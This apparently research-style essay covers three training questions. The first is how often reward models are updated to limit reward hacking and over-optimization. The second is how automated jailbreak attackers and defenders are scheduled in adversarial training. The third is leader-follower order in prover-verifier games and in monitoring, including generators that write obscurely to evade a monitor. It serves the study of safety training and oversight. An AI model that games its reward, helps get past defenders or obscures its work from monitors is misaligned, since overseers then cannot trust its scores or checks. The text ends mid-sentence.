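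Replacing a model can change a team's conversations even more than training it does. When Xie and colleagues swapped one member of a trained team for a newer, larger model, accuracy immediately fell by 18 points. Standardizing the message format and training the new model to imitate the old one on 500 sample conversations reduced the drop to 2.9 points. Their improvement bound covers the updates after a replacement but not the replacement itself. An upgraded monitor therefore needs to be checked against the current generator, just as a retrained one does, even if it scores higher on every standard benchmark.

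## How often should a reward model be updated while its policy trains?

If a reward model stays frozen for too long, its policy learns to write bad replies that score well. Updating the reward model can prevent this, but more frequent updates aren't always better. In the experiments so far, the source of the new labels matters at least as much as the timing of the updates. A reward model trained on labels that it or its policy produced can still score replies incorrectly, even if it was updated recently.

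### The gap between predicted and true reward

Reward hacking builds up over many rounds of training. In each round, the policy learns to write more replies like its highest-scoring ones, including some that the reward model overestimates. As these become more common, the reward model scores the policy's replies less accurately, even though its own parameters haven't changed. Researchers call this over-optimization.

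A reward model normally learns from the initial policy's replies. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why more labels on those replies don't solve the problem when the policy changes. A model of limited capacity can't match human judgement everywhere. Unlimited labels would make it as good as it can be at judging the initial policy's replies, but a different reward model would generally judge a later policy's replies better.

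The safety property can be written as a limit on overestimation. If x stands for the policy's parameters and y for the reward model's, the limit is

g(x, y) = average of [predicted reward − true reward] over the policy's current replies ≤ d.

A limit on how far the reward model's average score can exceed the replies' average true value is a coupled constraint, because the gap depends on both the reward model and the policy. Suppose ordinary replies are worth 0.6 and the reward model scores them correctly, while padded replies are worth 0.2 but score 0.9. If the policy pads 5% of its replies, the gap is 0.035. If training raises that share to 50%, the gap grows to 0.35 with no change in the reward model. Accuracy on a fixed set of test replies is separable, meaning it depends only on the reward model, so it can't detect this increase.

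Many reward models learn only to rank replies, so their scores have no natural zero or scale. To measure the gap between predicted and true rewards, a trainer must first put both on the same scale. The true reward is also usually unknown. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced a substitute that most later experiments use, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judges and labels the training data for a smaller reward model.

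### Three schedules

| Schedule | What happens | Replies the reward model learns from | Where exploitation can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | The reward model trains once, then only the policy trains | The initial policy's | At any point after the policy's first update, with no later correction |
| Refreshed between phases | The reward model retrains, then the policy trains for a phase, and the cycle repeats | Those written before each phase | During a phase, until the next refresh |
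| Updated alongside | Both models update on every batch or every few batches | Those of the latest policy or one slightly older | Between updates, or wherever the new labels are wrong |

In the 2017 work that popularized learning from human preferences, Christiano and colleagues found that freezing the reward model can harm training. When the reward model learned only from early play, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any.

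### When does repeated retraining settle?

Retraining the reward model changes the policy, which changes the replies used for the next retraining. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study loops of this kind, in which a prediction influences what it predicts. Their example is a bank's credit model, which leads loan applicants to change the details it looks at. Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the data that appear once the model is in use. Here θ describes the reward model, and D(θ) contains correctly labelled replies from a policy trained against it. Each retraining chooses

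θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ).

A reward model is "performatively stable" if retraining leaves it unchanged, because it already fits the replies that its own policy writes. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Moving the parameters by one unit moves the data distribution by at most ε, measured by how far probability has to shift to turn one distribution into the other. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ in every direction, and β limits how fast its gradient can change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, seven rounds remove 99% of the distance, but if it is 0.9, the same reduction can take 44 rounds.

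Without the condition, retraining can cycle. One of the paper's examples can be adapted to a reward model with a single adjustable number, its score for long replies. If the score is at least ½, the policy pads every reply, and long replies are worth 0. If it is below ½, the policy writes at length only when a question needs it, and long replies are worth 1. Retraining therefore moves the score between 1 and 0 forever, and in every other round the reward model overestimates long replies by a full point. This happens even though the two models take turns updating and every label is correct.

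Smaller reward-model updates reduce the damage. If the score moves only 10% of the way to its new value each round, it ends up alternating between about 0.47 and 0.53. The policy still pads in every other round, but the overestimate in those rounds is 0.53 instead of 1. Training on the labels from all earlier rounds also keeps the score near ½. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for a class of problems. If the last two datasets are averaged, retraining settles even when the paper's measure of how strongly the data respond to the model is up to 15% above the usual threshold.

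A trainer can also make the policy respond less strongly to score changes by increasing the weight w of the KL penalty. Raising one reply's score by Δ relative to another eventually multiplies its relative odds by e^(Δ/w). At w = 0.05, the weight Ackermann and colleagues used, a change of only 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 7. Shorter policy phases also weaken the response, because the policy stops before it has fully adapted.

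*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) compares a "greedy" schedule, which releases a new version of the model after every update, with a "lazy" one, which makes many updates between releases. When the data respond only weakly to the released model, the greedy schedule converges almost as fast as ordinary training. The lazy schedule can reach the same accuracy with far fewer releases, which matters if every release means another phase of policy training. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) analyses both schedules when the stable point moves over time, as it might when users start asking new kinds of questions. The error bounds in that case also include the total movement of the stable point.

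These theorems are a rough guide at best. They assume that the data respond fully as soon as the model changes, whereas a policy needs many steps to adapt. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that retraining has no convergence guarantee if any of the conditions fails, and the loss of a neural network lacks the required curvature in its parameters. A stable reward model can also be a poor one. It is the best fit to its own policy's replies, but it may still overestimate them by more than d.

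### Refreshing between phases

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the loop for four rounds. In each round, they collected the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, labelled them with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, trained a new reward model on the labels, and trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million. Most results are averages over eight random seeds.

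In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200 (measured with natural logarithms). By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. The gap between the reward model and the gold model narrowed with each round, mostly in the first three, but never closed. Within every round, the two models' scores drifted apart again as the policy moved away from the replies in the latest training data, so each update corrected earlier exploitation but still left room for more.

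Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, partly because by the fourth round the pooled reward model had four times as many labels as the first one. But reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 instructions also outperformed the first one, so newer replies helped even when the amount of data didn't grow.

A reward model update can come too late to help a policy that has already over-optimized. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy instead of restarting from the original one, it over-optimized in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Its replies had become less varied, so the new reward model had fewer good alternatives to reward. Restarting the policy each round was the most reliable choice, but it discarded any useful progress.

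Ackermann and colleagues refreshed the reward model without collecting new labels. After each policy phase, they retrained it on the original labelled pairs, giving more weight to replies the new policy was more likely to write. They also moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy. In a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the gold model rated the policy's summaries above the reference summaries 62.9% of the time when the reward model was frozen. With two refreshes, the rate rose to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds.

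The reweighting may have contributed little to that gain. To limit the influence of extreme weights, the researchers raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 1,000 into 1.007. In a separate test with one seed, moving only the KL reference point raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore required no updating of the reward model.

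The same paper contains the most direct test of refresh frequency. The researchers retrained the reward model after every 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 training samples, and the longest interval gave the best final reward. They suspect this is because each refresh also reset the network that estimates how well the policy is doing, so the policy learned from poor estimates until that network recovered. The test used one seed and no new labels, so it mainly shows that frequent refreshes can harm training when they add little new information.

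### Updating both models throughout

The answer changes when new labels are collected during training. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter policy with labels from a larger model that simulated human choices. The frozen schedule collected all its labels on responses from the initial policy. The periodic schedule retrained the reward model and the policy from scratch after every 400 batches of 64 labels. The online schedule updated the reward model after each batch and then used it to update the policy, so the updates were sequential.

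The periodic and online schedules both did much better than the frozen one. The researchers say that shorter periods between updates bring larger gains but require more computation. Their best method, which updates online and collects labels on pairs of replies that the reward model is unsure of, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the frozen schedule's performance with 200,000. However, the schedules also differed in ways other than update frequency. For example, the online version trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 replies to each prompt.

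Even with new labels in every batch, the online policy improved at first, then collapsed. The training signal for a reply was p − ½, where p is the predicted probability that people would prefer it to its rival. In a pair with a 70–30 split, the better reply gets +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. Adding a small positive constant to both signals prevented the collapse. A constant of 0.05, for instance, changes them to +0.25 and −0.15, so training pushes the better reply up harder than it pushes the worse one down.

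Cooper, the method of Hong and colleagues, updates both models simultaneously in every training step and teaches the reward model to rank a correct solution above a wrong rewrite of it. The initial reward model has 1.5 billion parameters and sees the reference answer to each problem. The researchers trained it on 58,700 solutions that the rule-based program Math-Verify and a language model had labelled the same way. During Cooper's training, the policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, and the trainer picks one at random from those that Math-Verify accepts. A language model then rewrites that solution to make it wrong, and tries again if Math-Verify accepts the rewrite.

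The method relies on Math-Verify's acceptances being more reliable than its rejections. On a benchmark of 1,098 solutions, 345 of the 360 it accepted were correct, or 96%. But it accepted only 63% of the correct solutions, because it often failed to recognize answers in unusual formats, and 28% of the solutions it rejected were correct. The check on the rewrite is therefore weaker than the check on the original solution. If Math-Verify accepts none of the 16 solutions to a problem, the reward model learns nothing from that problem, so it gets the least correction on problems the policy can't solve.

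The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for two small policies.

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Co-trained reward model (Cooper) | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The paper prints an average of 38.9% for Qwen with the frozen reward model, but the five scores beside it average 29.2%.)

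With the frozen reward model, training scores jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120, as if almost every solution were correct, while accuracy on test problems collapsed. With Cooper, the scores stayed around 0.5. The co-trained reward model also stayed about 89.7% accurate on the fixed benchmark, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence of stability. But the frozen model's accuracy on that benchmark was 89.4% throughout training, even while the policy was exploiting the model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) likewise warns that a reward model's benchmark accuracy may not predict how well it works in reinforcement learning.

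Cooper prevented the collapse, but so did Math-Verify alone, with accuracy only half a percentage point lower. The co-trained reward model differed from the frozen one both in being updated and in receiving Math-Verify's verdicts on new solutions. Hong and colleagues didn't test less frequent updates with the same verdicts, so their results don't show that the reward model has to be updated at every step.

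*RL Tango* (2025) trains its generator for three steps and then its verifier for one step on newly written solutions, which makes the method sequential. The verifier judges each line of a solution and then the whole. Its reward depends on whether the overall verdict matches the answer key. The generator receives reward for correct final answers and for lines that the verifier approves.

In a small experiment on joining the last letters of words, a generator trained with a frozen verifier made no progress for 20 steps and finished below one trained with no verifier. The generator did best when both models were learning. The researchers didn't compare the three-to-one ratio with others, but they found that an updating verifier can fail by itself. Early in training, most solutions were wrong, and the verifier soon learned to reject everything. If 90% of solutions are wrong, a verifier that rejects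 everything is right 90% of the time but useless to the generator. The researchers fixed this by giving more weight to the rare correct solutions.

### What ties the reward model to the truth?

Co-training prevents reward hacking only if the new labels carry information about the truth. A reward model that retrains on its own labels for its policy's replies already fits them perfectly, so it doesn't change. Every reward model is then stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense, including one that the policy is exploiting, and updating it more often makes no difference.

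Rewarding a policy with its own labels can be worse than using no labels. *Co-rewarding* (2025) trained models on mathematics problems without an answer key and measured the accuracy of the labels used instead. When the label was the policy's own majority answer, accuracy rose briefly and then fell to zero. A policy can earn full reward under this rule by giving the same wrong answer every time. Labels from a reference model that never changed stayed about 25% accurate, while labels from a teacher that slowly followed the policy kept improving. The lag helped because the policy couldn't immediately change the labels that rewarded it. Nothing outside the two models checks the slow teacher's labels, however, so a mistake that both models share could persist.

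Ackermann and colleagues also tested an earlier method that retrains the reward model on new replies with synthetic labels. It did worse than a frozen reward model in three of four comparisons. In summarization with the 1-billion-parameter policy, its win rate was 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for the frozen model, and varied far more between seeds. The reward model was trained on the policy's latest replies, but their labels weren't reliable enough to help.

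The more successful systems take replies from the current policy and labels from an outside source, which is an answer key in Cooper and *RL Tango* and a gold model in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues. These outside labels may cover only part of the reward. The answer key in *RL Tango* checks the verifier's overall verdict but not its judgements of individual lines, which also contribute to the generator's reward. The researchers reduce the weight on those judgements during training, from 0.1 to 0.001 in the main runs, partly to limit reward hacking. If labels come from people who tend to prefer confident mistakes to cautious answers, the reward model will learn that preference however often it updates.

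A trainer can also check the gap directly with trusted labels before accepting an update. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, 1,000 labelled replies give 95% confidence that the true average gap is no more than about 0.02 above the estimate. Checking at each of the 6,000 policy steps in one of Wolf and colleagues' rounds would take 6 million labels, while checking only at the end of the round would take 1,000. A program such as Math-Verify makes frequent checks practical, and it tends to overstate the gap rather than understate it. On the benchmark above, it would have made a perfect reward model appear to overrate replies by 17 percentage points.

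Checking a reward-model update takes fewer new labels than checking a policy update. A new reward model can score the same held-out replies as the old one, and the labels on those replies remain valid as long as the policy hasn't changed. A new policy writes new replies, which need new labels. With a fixed labelling budget, a trainer could therefore check every reward-model update against one set of labels and spend the rest of the budget on labelling the policy's new replies.

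## Should an attacker and a defender be trained at once or in turns?

Both training at once and training in turns have produced defenders that block most attacks and still answer most harmless requests. The published results don't show which schedule is better, because the methods also differ in their judges, rewards and starting models. In the experiments that changed one thing at a time, averaging the models that write the training text made a much larger difference than changing the length of the turns.

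### Four ways to schedule the contest

In all four methods below, an attacker rewrites harmful requests to get past the defender, and a judge scores the answers. The defender also trains on harmless requests, because otherwise it could win by refusing everything.

AdvGame, the method of Paulus and colleagues, updates the attacker and the defender simultaneously, using the same batch. At each step, the attacker writes two versions of a request, the defender answers each version twice, and a judge picks the better of each pair. The attacker has to make the defender misjudge the request while keeping the request's original meaning. Its reward isn't the exact opposite of the defender's, because it could then win by making the defender write gibberish.

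The judge compares the attacker's two versions using the defender's better answer to each. The attacker therefore trains against a slightly improved defender, much as in look-ahead methods for opposing objectives. In a separate test, training with this step produced a slightly better defender than training without it.

*MAGIC* trains the defender for 15 steps with the attacker frozen, then the attacker for 15 steps with the defender frozen. Each step uses text that the current pair has just written. The two rewards are opposites, apart from a bonus that keeps the attacker's output in the right format. The paper presents this schedule as an approximation to a two-level problem in which the defender finds its best answer to every possible prompt, and the attacker then finds its best prompts against that defender. The defender is unlikely to reach its best response in 15 steps, so the attacker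 then trains against a defender with weaknesses that longer training might have removed.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* first trains the attacker against a frozen GPT-4.1. The attacker and a smaller defender then take turns training, ten steps at a time. In the defender's turns, half the requests are harmful ones rewritten by the attacker, and the other half are harmless ones that go straight to the defender. Unlike in the other three methods, the attacker never disguises harmless requests.

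Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train one model as both attacker and defender. Their method, Self-RedTeam, uses attacks and answers from one batch in the same update, so neither role is frozen. The trainer normalizes rewards separately for each role to stop the opposite rewards from cancelling out. Training took 44–48% longer than training a defender alone but needed no extra memory. Paulus and colleagues object that a model able to write harmful attacks is unsafe as a defender, and *MAGIC* objects that the two roles pull the same parameters in opposite directions.

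*The Alignment Waltz* describes WaltzRL, which trains a feedback agent to improve a conversation agent's answers instead of training an attacker against a defender. Both agents learn from the same batch, and neither gains from the other's failure. Unsafe answers on WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, fell from 39.0% to 4.6%. Unnecessary refusals on OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests that look harmful, fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. The feedback agent stays in use after training, so these figures are for both agents together and aren't directly comparable with those for a defender alone.

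### Measured safety and usefulness

All four attacker-defender papers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a defender and tested it on WildJailbreak, which also includes harmless requests written to look like attacks. The table shows results before and after training.

| Method | Schedule | Judge in the test | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | Together | GPT-4o | 69.6% → 8.5% | 100.0% → 94.4% |
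| *MAGIC* | 15-step turns | Qwen3Guard | 70.1% → 19.8% | 99.2% → 96.8% |
| *Learning to Attack and Defend* | 10-step turns | The benchmark's recommended classifier | 85.9% → 31.7% | 99.2% → 95.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | Together, one model | WildGuard | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% |

This ranking is weak evidence about the schedules. The attack success rate before training ranges from 69.6% to 86.4%, although all four papers used the same starting model. Simultaneous training also produced both the lowest and the highest success rates after training. *Learning to Attack and Defend* lists AdvGame's 8.5% beside its own results, but that figure comes from a different judge.

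The choice of judge matters even more when the same judge also supplied the reward, as Qwen3Guard did in *MAGIC*. On 320 plain harmful requests from HarmBench, another safety benchmark, the success rate fell from 25.0% to 1.9% when scored by Qwen3Guard, but only from 25.6% to 13.4% when scored by GPT-4o. The defender may have learned partly to score well with Qwen3Guard. Liu and colleagues tested for this problem by training with Qwen3Guard and scoring with WildGuard. The success rate on WildJailbreak was 44.1%, slightly better than when WildGuard was used for both, so their gains weren't just a product of the training judge.

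The models mostly stayed as useful for general tasks under both schedules. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed within 0.2 points of the original for AdvGame, *MAGIC* and *Learning to Attack and Defend*. But on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions, the win rate of *MAGIC*'s larger 14-billion-parameter defender fell from 38.1% to 31.0%.

### Forgetting old attacks

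Liu and colleagues argue that when attack and defence are trained in separate phases, the attacker exploits obsolete weaknesses and the defender is always behind. To see how update order affects this, suppose there are two kinds of attack, A and B, and the defender can guard against only one at a time. The attacker always switches to the unguarded kind, and the defender always guards against the kind it last faced.

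If the attacker and defender take turns, the attack succeeds after every attacker turn and fails after every defender turn. If they are updated at the same time, it succeeds in half the rounds. The defender keeps forgetting under both schedules, but taking turns can hide this. A trainer who tests only after the defender's turn will always measure an attack success rate of 0%, although one more attacker turn would raise it to 100%.

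Real defenders can guard against many attacks at once, so they may forget only some of what they learned. Testing every saved attacker against every saved defender can show how much they forget. *MAGIC* includes such a test on HarmBench, with models from different stages of training, and reports that the contest gradually stabilized.

### Overfitting to the current opponent

A model can also become too specialized in beating its training partner. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. When both roles kept learning, no tactic made up more than 30%.

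The attacker in *Learning to Attack and Defend* narrowed in the same way. After 200 training steps against a frozen GPT-4.1, it relied almost entirely on fictional framings. Rewarding more varied wording lowered its success rate by about ten points without producing different strategies. The researchers report that attacks also tend to become less diverse when both models train, so alternating training doesn't necessarily prevent the problem. They kept the version of the defender from when the attacker's reward levelled off, because further training risked fitting it to a few strategies.

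*MAGIC*'s defender also appears to have adapted to its own attacker. Against the untrained Qwen model, the trained attacker succeeded 58.0% of the time, compared with 37.3% for an untrained attacker. Against the *MAGIC* defender, the trained attacker did slightly worse than the untrained one, succeeding 9.0% of the time compared with 10.5%. Judging a defender by its training partner's low success rate can therefore overstate its safety.

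Continuing to train the attacker had mixed effects. In AdvGame, it lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak to 8.5%, compared with 16.6% when the attacker learned only the output format. In MAGIC, the full method had a higher attack success rate than a version with a frozen attacker (19.8% vs. 12.7%), but it answered more harmless requests (96.8% vs. 91.6%).

### One side overpowering the other

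If the defender improves too quickly, the attacker may stop learning. *Learning to Attack and Defend* uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same request. If all the attempts earn the same reward, they provide no learning signal. Suppose each attack either succeeds or fails, and the attacker makes eight attempts at each request. With a 20% chance of success per attempt, 83% of requests produce at least one success to learn from, but with a 1% chance, only 8% do.

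The researchers found that deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones, so the defender dominates when both models start untrained. Removing the attacker's head start raised the average success rate on WildJailbreak from 21.8% to 32.1% and tripled the standard deviation between runs to 16.9 points. The method also scores the attacker's prompts directly, so the attacker can learn even when every attack fails.

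Longer attacker turns or a higher attacker learning rate might also help a weak attacker catch up. The higher learning rate could be used with simultaneous or sequential updates, but longer turns require the models to alternate.

### Collapse to refusal

A defender can reduce successful attacks by refusing anything that looks suspicious. This has happened under several schedules:

- When *MAGIC*'s researchers trained a defender without an attacker, it answered only 49.6% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak.
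- LifelongSA, an earlier method that alternates long phases, produced a defender that answered 11.2% in tests by Paulus and colleagues.
- AdvGame's simultaneous updates reduced the share from 98.8% to 69.9% when the defender was Llama-3.1-8B.

Refusal can increase with either order or with no attacker, so the training data and rewards are more likely causes than the schedule. Paulus and colleagues attribute the drop for Llama to a weaker attacker, which didn't produce enough convincing examples of harmless requests that look harmful. They suggest adding more of these examples to the training data.

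### Averaged models, opponent pools and KL penalties

When Paulus and colleagues generated AdvGame's training text with the latest models instead of with running averages of them, the attack success rate rose from 8.5% to 49.5% on WildJailbreak and from 4.7% to 19.9% on HarmBench. They suggest that averaging keeps each model from adjusting too much to its opponent's latest change.

The benefit of averaging depended on the learning method, so a trainer can't assume it will stabilize every method. AdvGame normally uses a form of DPO, which suits older data. When Paulus and colleagues replaced it with GRPO, averaging raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 22.3% to 55.6%.

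How far the average lags behind the current model is unclear. The paper gives the formula

new average = (1 − γ) × old average + γ × current model,

with γ = 0.95. Taken literally, this gives the current model 95% of the weight, so there is almost no smoothing. But the paper also calls γ a decay rate, which usually means that the old average keeps 95% of the weight. In that case, the average lags about 19 steps behind, and everything more than 100 steps old contributes less than 1%. Even this slower average would do little to preserve defences against attacks from much earlier in training.

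The trainer can keep a pool of old attackers or their attacks and mix them into later batches, so the defender also trains against earlier opponents. This resembles fictitious play, a 1951 method in which each player responds to the opponent's whole history instead of the latest move. In the example with attacks A and B, the defender would eventually guard against each about half the time, and no attacker could then succeed much more than half the time.

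Old attack prompts remain useful because the current defender can write new answers for the judge to score, but the old scores go out of date and shouldn't be reused. Saving the attackers themselves takes more storage and computation, but saved attackers can also write new attacks. None of the four methods trains against a pool of earlier opponents. *MAGIC*'s "attack pool" is a dataset of rewritten requests used to prepare the attacker before it trains against the defender. *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests, as future work, training the attacker against a varied pool of defenders.

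KL penalties add the curvature that helps opposing models converge, and they also help keep the attacker's prompts readable and preserve the defender's general usefulness. AdvGame uses a weight of 0.1 for both models. *Learning to Attack and Defend* uses 0.1 for the attacker and 0.05 for the defender, Self-RedTeam uses 0.01, and *MAGIC* uses none. *MAGIC*'s 7-billion-parameter defender still kept most of its usefulness, so a KL penalty isn't always necessary. However, training stopped after 200 of the planned 300 steps, which may have limited how far the defender moved from its starting point.

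### What is the evidence about order?

Paulus and colleagues describe alternating training as inefficient and potentially unstable, but they didn't test an alternating version of AdvGame. Their criticism is most convincing when the phases are long, because the frozen opponent becomes badly outdated. It applies less well when the models alternate after every step, which is more stable than simultaneous steps in simple games with opposing objectives.

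Their comparison with LifelongSA doesn't settle the question either. AdvGame's Llama defender was much more useful, scoring 41.0 on the ArenaHard benchmark against LifelongSA's 4.4, though it allowed more successful attacks on WildJailbreak, 6.4% against 0.1%. But LifelongSA started from a slightly older Llama model, learned by imitating its successful attempts and retrained its defender from scratch in each cycle. Any of these differences could have affected the results.

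*Learning to Attack and Defend* comes closer to a direct test. The researchers shortened the turns from ten steps to one, kept everything else the same, and ran each version three times.

| Turn length | WildJailbreak attacks | HarmBench attacks | DAN attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 22.9% ± 5.8 |
| 1 step | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 28.2% ± 5.9 |

Ten-step turns did slightly better than single-step turns on all three benchmarks, but the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The largest difference is 5.3 points on DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts from the internet. With three runs of each version, its 95% confidence interval extends from about 8 points in favour of single steps to 19 points in favour of ten-step turns. Both versions train the attacker and defender in turns, so the experiment tests turn length and not whether the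 models should update together.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* found that GRPO worked well with alternating updates, whereas Paulus and colleagues had found it unstable with simultaneous ones. The alternating updates could explain the difference, but the paper also gave its attacker a head start, normalized several rewards separately and used a different judge.

In theory, the best final defender can be the same under both schedules. If a prompt makes clear whether the request is harmful, the defender's best answer doesn't depend on which attacker wrote it. The attacker determines only which prompts the defender trains on. *MAGIC* proves that a defender that gives the best answer to every prompt is always safe, as judged by the reward model, if a safe fallback such as refusal is available. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for a Nash equilibrium. Neither theorem shows that training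 reaches that point or stays safe along the way. Real defenders see only a small fraction of possible prompts, so update order could still affect the final model by changing which prompts they train on.

A fair experiment would use the same models, rewards, judge and number of updates for every schedule. In each round, the trainer would collect one batch for the attacker and another for the defender. The only difference would be whether the attacks in the defender's batch came from the attacker before its update (simultaneous) or after it (sequential). A third group with 15-step turns would show whether turn length matters more than order.

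A judge not used in training should score the results, including answers to harmless requests. The researchers should test after both the attacker's and the defender's updates, and try every saved attacker against every saved defender. They should also train a new attacker against each final defender to look for weaknesses that the original attacker didn't expose.

The effect of order in a single round shrinks with the square of the step size, so the simultaneous and single-step sequential versions may be hard to tell apart at normal learning rates. Repeating the experiment at higher rates would show whether a gap appears. If results vary between runs by about 6 points, as they did on WildJailbreak, detecting a 5-point difference with 80% probability would take about 23 runs of each schedule. Liu and colleagues' runs took two to four hours on four GPUs. At four hours each, 23 runs of all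 three schedules would take about 12 days on the same hardware, although training two separate models would take longer.

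## In debate, proof checking and monitoring, which model should adapt to the other?

In theory, the checker in proof checking should settle on its rules first, and the model that writes the proofs should adapt to them. In one form of debate, the model making the argument should go first and its critic should adapt. Developers need to test a monitor on each new generator before release, whichever of the two trained last. Going first here means choosing while anticipating the other model's response, and training the models in turns doesn't by itself make either one do this.

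### Leading and following

In game theory, a leader commits to a strategy knowing that the follower will see it and choose a best response. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium. At a Nash equilibrium, each player instead treats the other's strategy as fixed.

Suppose a generator writes solutions and a monitor checks them. The monitor can skim or read in full. The generator can write obscurely, write clearly, or add notes explaining each step. Each cell lists the monitor's payoff first, then the generator's.

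| | Obscure | Clear | Annotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skim | 2, 2 | 4, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Read in full | 1, 0 | 3, 4 | 5, 3 |

The outcome depends on who commits first:

- If both choose at once, the monitor skims and the generator writes obscurely, for payoffs of 2 and 2. Annotating always earns the generator less than writing clearly, and without annotations the monitor always does better by skimming.
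- If the monitor leads, it reads in full because the generator will then write clearly. The payoffs are 3 and 4.
- If the generator leads, it annotates because the monitor will then read in full. The payoffs are 5 and 3.

Both players do better with a leader than without one. The monitor does best as the follower, so leading isn't always an advantage.

Taking turns doesn't produce either of the better outcomes. If the monitor starts by reading everything and the generator starts by writing clearly, the monitor's best response is to skim, and the generator's best response to skimming is to write obscurely. Each model adapts to its partner's current behavior without accounting for how the partner will react next.

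A leader's update has to include that reaction. If F(x, y) is the leader's reward and y*(x) is the follower's best response to x, the leader should follow

∂F/∂x + (dy*/dx)ᵀ(∂F/∂y).

Ordinary training uses only the first term, under either update order. A trainer can add the second term by differentiating through the follower's training, which takes a lot of compute for large networks.

Giving the follower many steps for each leader step takes less compute, and it works when the two objectives are exact opposites. A follower at its best response has already made F as low as it can. Small changes in y then no longer affect F, so the second term is normally zero. When the objectives only partly conflict, extra follower steps aren't enough. In the table, the monitor would switch to skimming even if the generator had fully adapted to being read in full. The trainer could instead train a separate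 generator against each candidate monitor and keep the monitor with the best result.

### Why a verifier should commit first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a trusted but limited verifier and a more powerful prover. The verifier is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover is rewarded when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. A good verifier is complete, meaning that some prover can convince it that the answer is yes whenever that is true, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of this when the answer is no.

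The researchers analysed eight orders of play, which differ in which player commits first and when the players learn the problem. Committing means fixing a strategy, such as a network's weights. The prover always sends its message before the verifier answers, whatever the order of commitment.

| Who commits first | When the problem appears | Result at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | After the verifier commits (two orders) | A complete and sound verifier |
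| Neither | After both commit | Either a complete and sound verifier or a bad one, such as one that ignores the prover |
| Prover | After both commit | A prover whose messages reveal nothing |
| Either or neither | Before the verifier commits (four orders) | A verifier that can simply memorize the answer to that problem |

When the prover and verifier commit at the same time, they can get stuck without exchanging proofs. While the verifier ignores the prover's messages, the prover gains nothing by putting proofs in them, and without proofs the verifier gains nothing by reading them.

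A prover that commits first can lower its loss by hiding the truth. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the verifier gives to "yes". Suppose the correct answer is "yes" on half the problems. If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier's best response is to give "yes" a probability of 50% every time, and the prover's loss is 0.69. If the messages let the verifier give each correct answer a probability of 99%, the prover's loss rises to 2.31, because the verifier gives "yes" a probability of only 1% on the other half of the problems.

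In their experiments, Anil and colleagues trained the networks with alternating updates and aimed for a Nash equilibrium, because computing the leader's full gradient takes a lot of computation. In their game, every equilibrium with the verifier leading is also a Nash equilibrium, so a trainer can find a Nash equilibrium first and test it afterwards. On one task, they updated the verifier five times for each prover update. This moves the verifier towards the follower's role, whereas the theory favours having it lead, but the verifier still learned a sound rule. The ratio of updates therefore doesn't determine which equilibrium training will find.

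That task had a prover that saw a hidden bit and sent one of several tokens, including one that it could send only when the bit was 1. In another, the verifier had to find the colour of a plus sign in an image but could look at only part of the image, so the prover told it where to look. To test soundness, the researchers froze the verifier and then kept training the prover, or optimized its messages directly. The verifier rejected all false claims from the retrained provers and at least 99% of those in the optimized messages. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none. (The paper labels these figures both "precision" and "specificity", but a score of zero makes sense only for specificity, the share of false claims rejected.)

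### Provers that try to fool a language model

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to language models solving grade-school mathematics problems. They proved that a verifier-leading equilibrium is equivalent to a complete and sound verifier, provided that the prover can represent any strategy. Their training then approximated that equilibrium in rounds:

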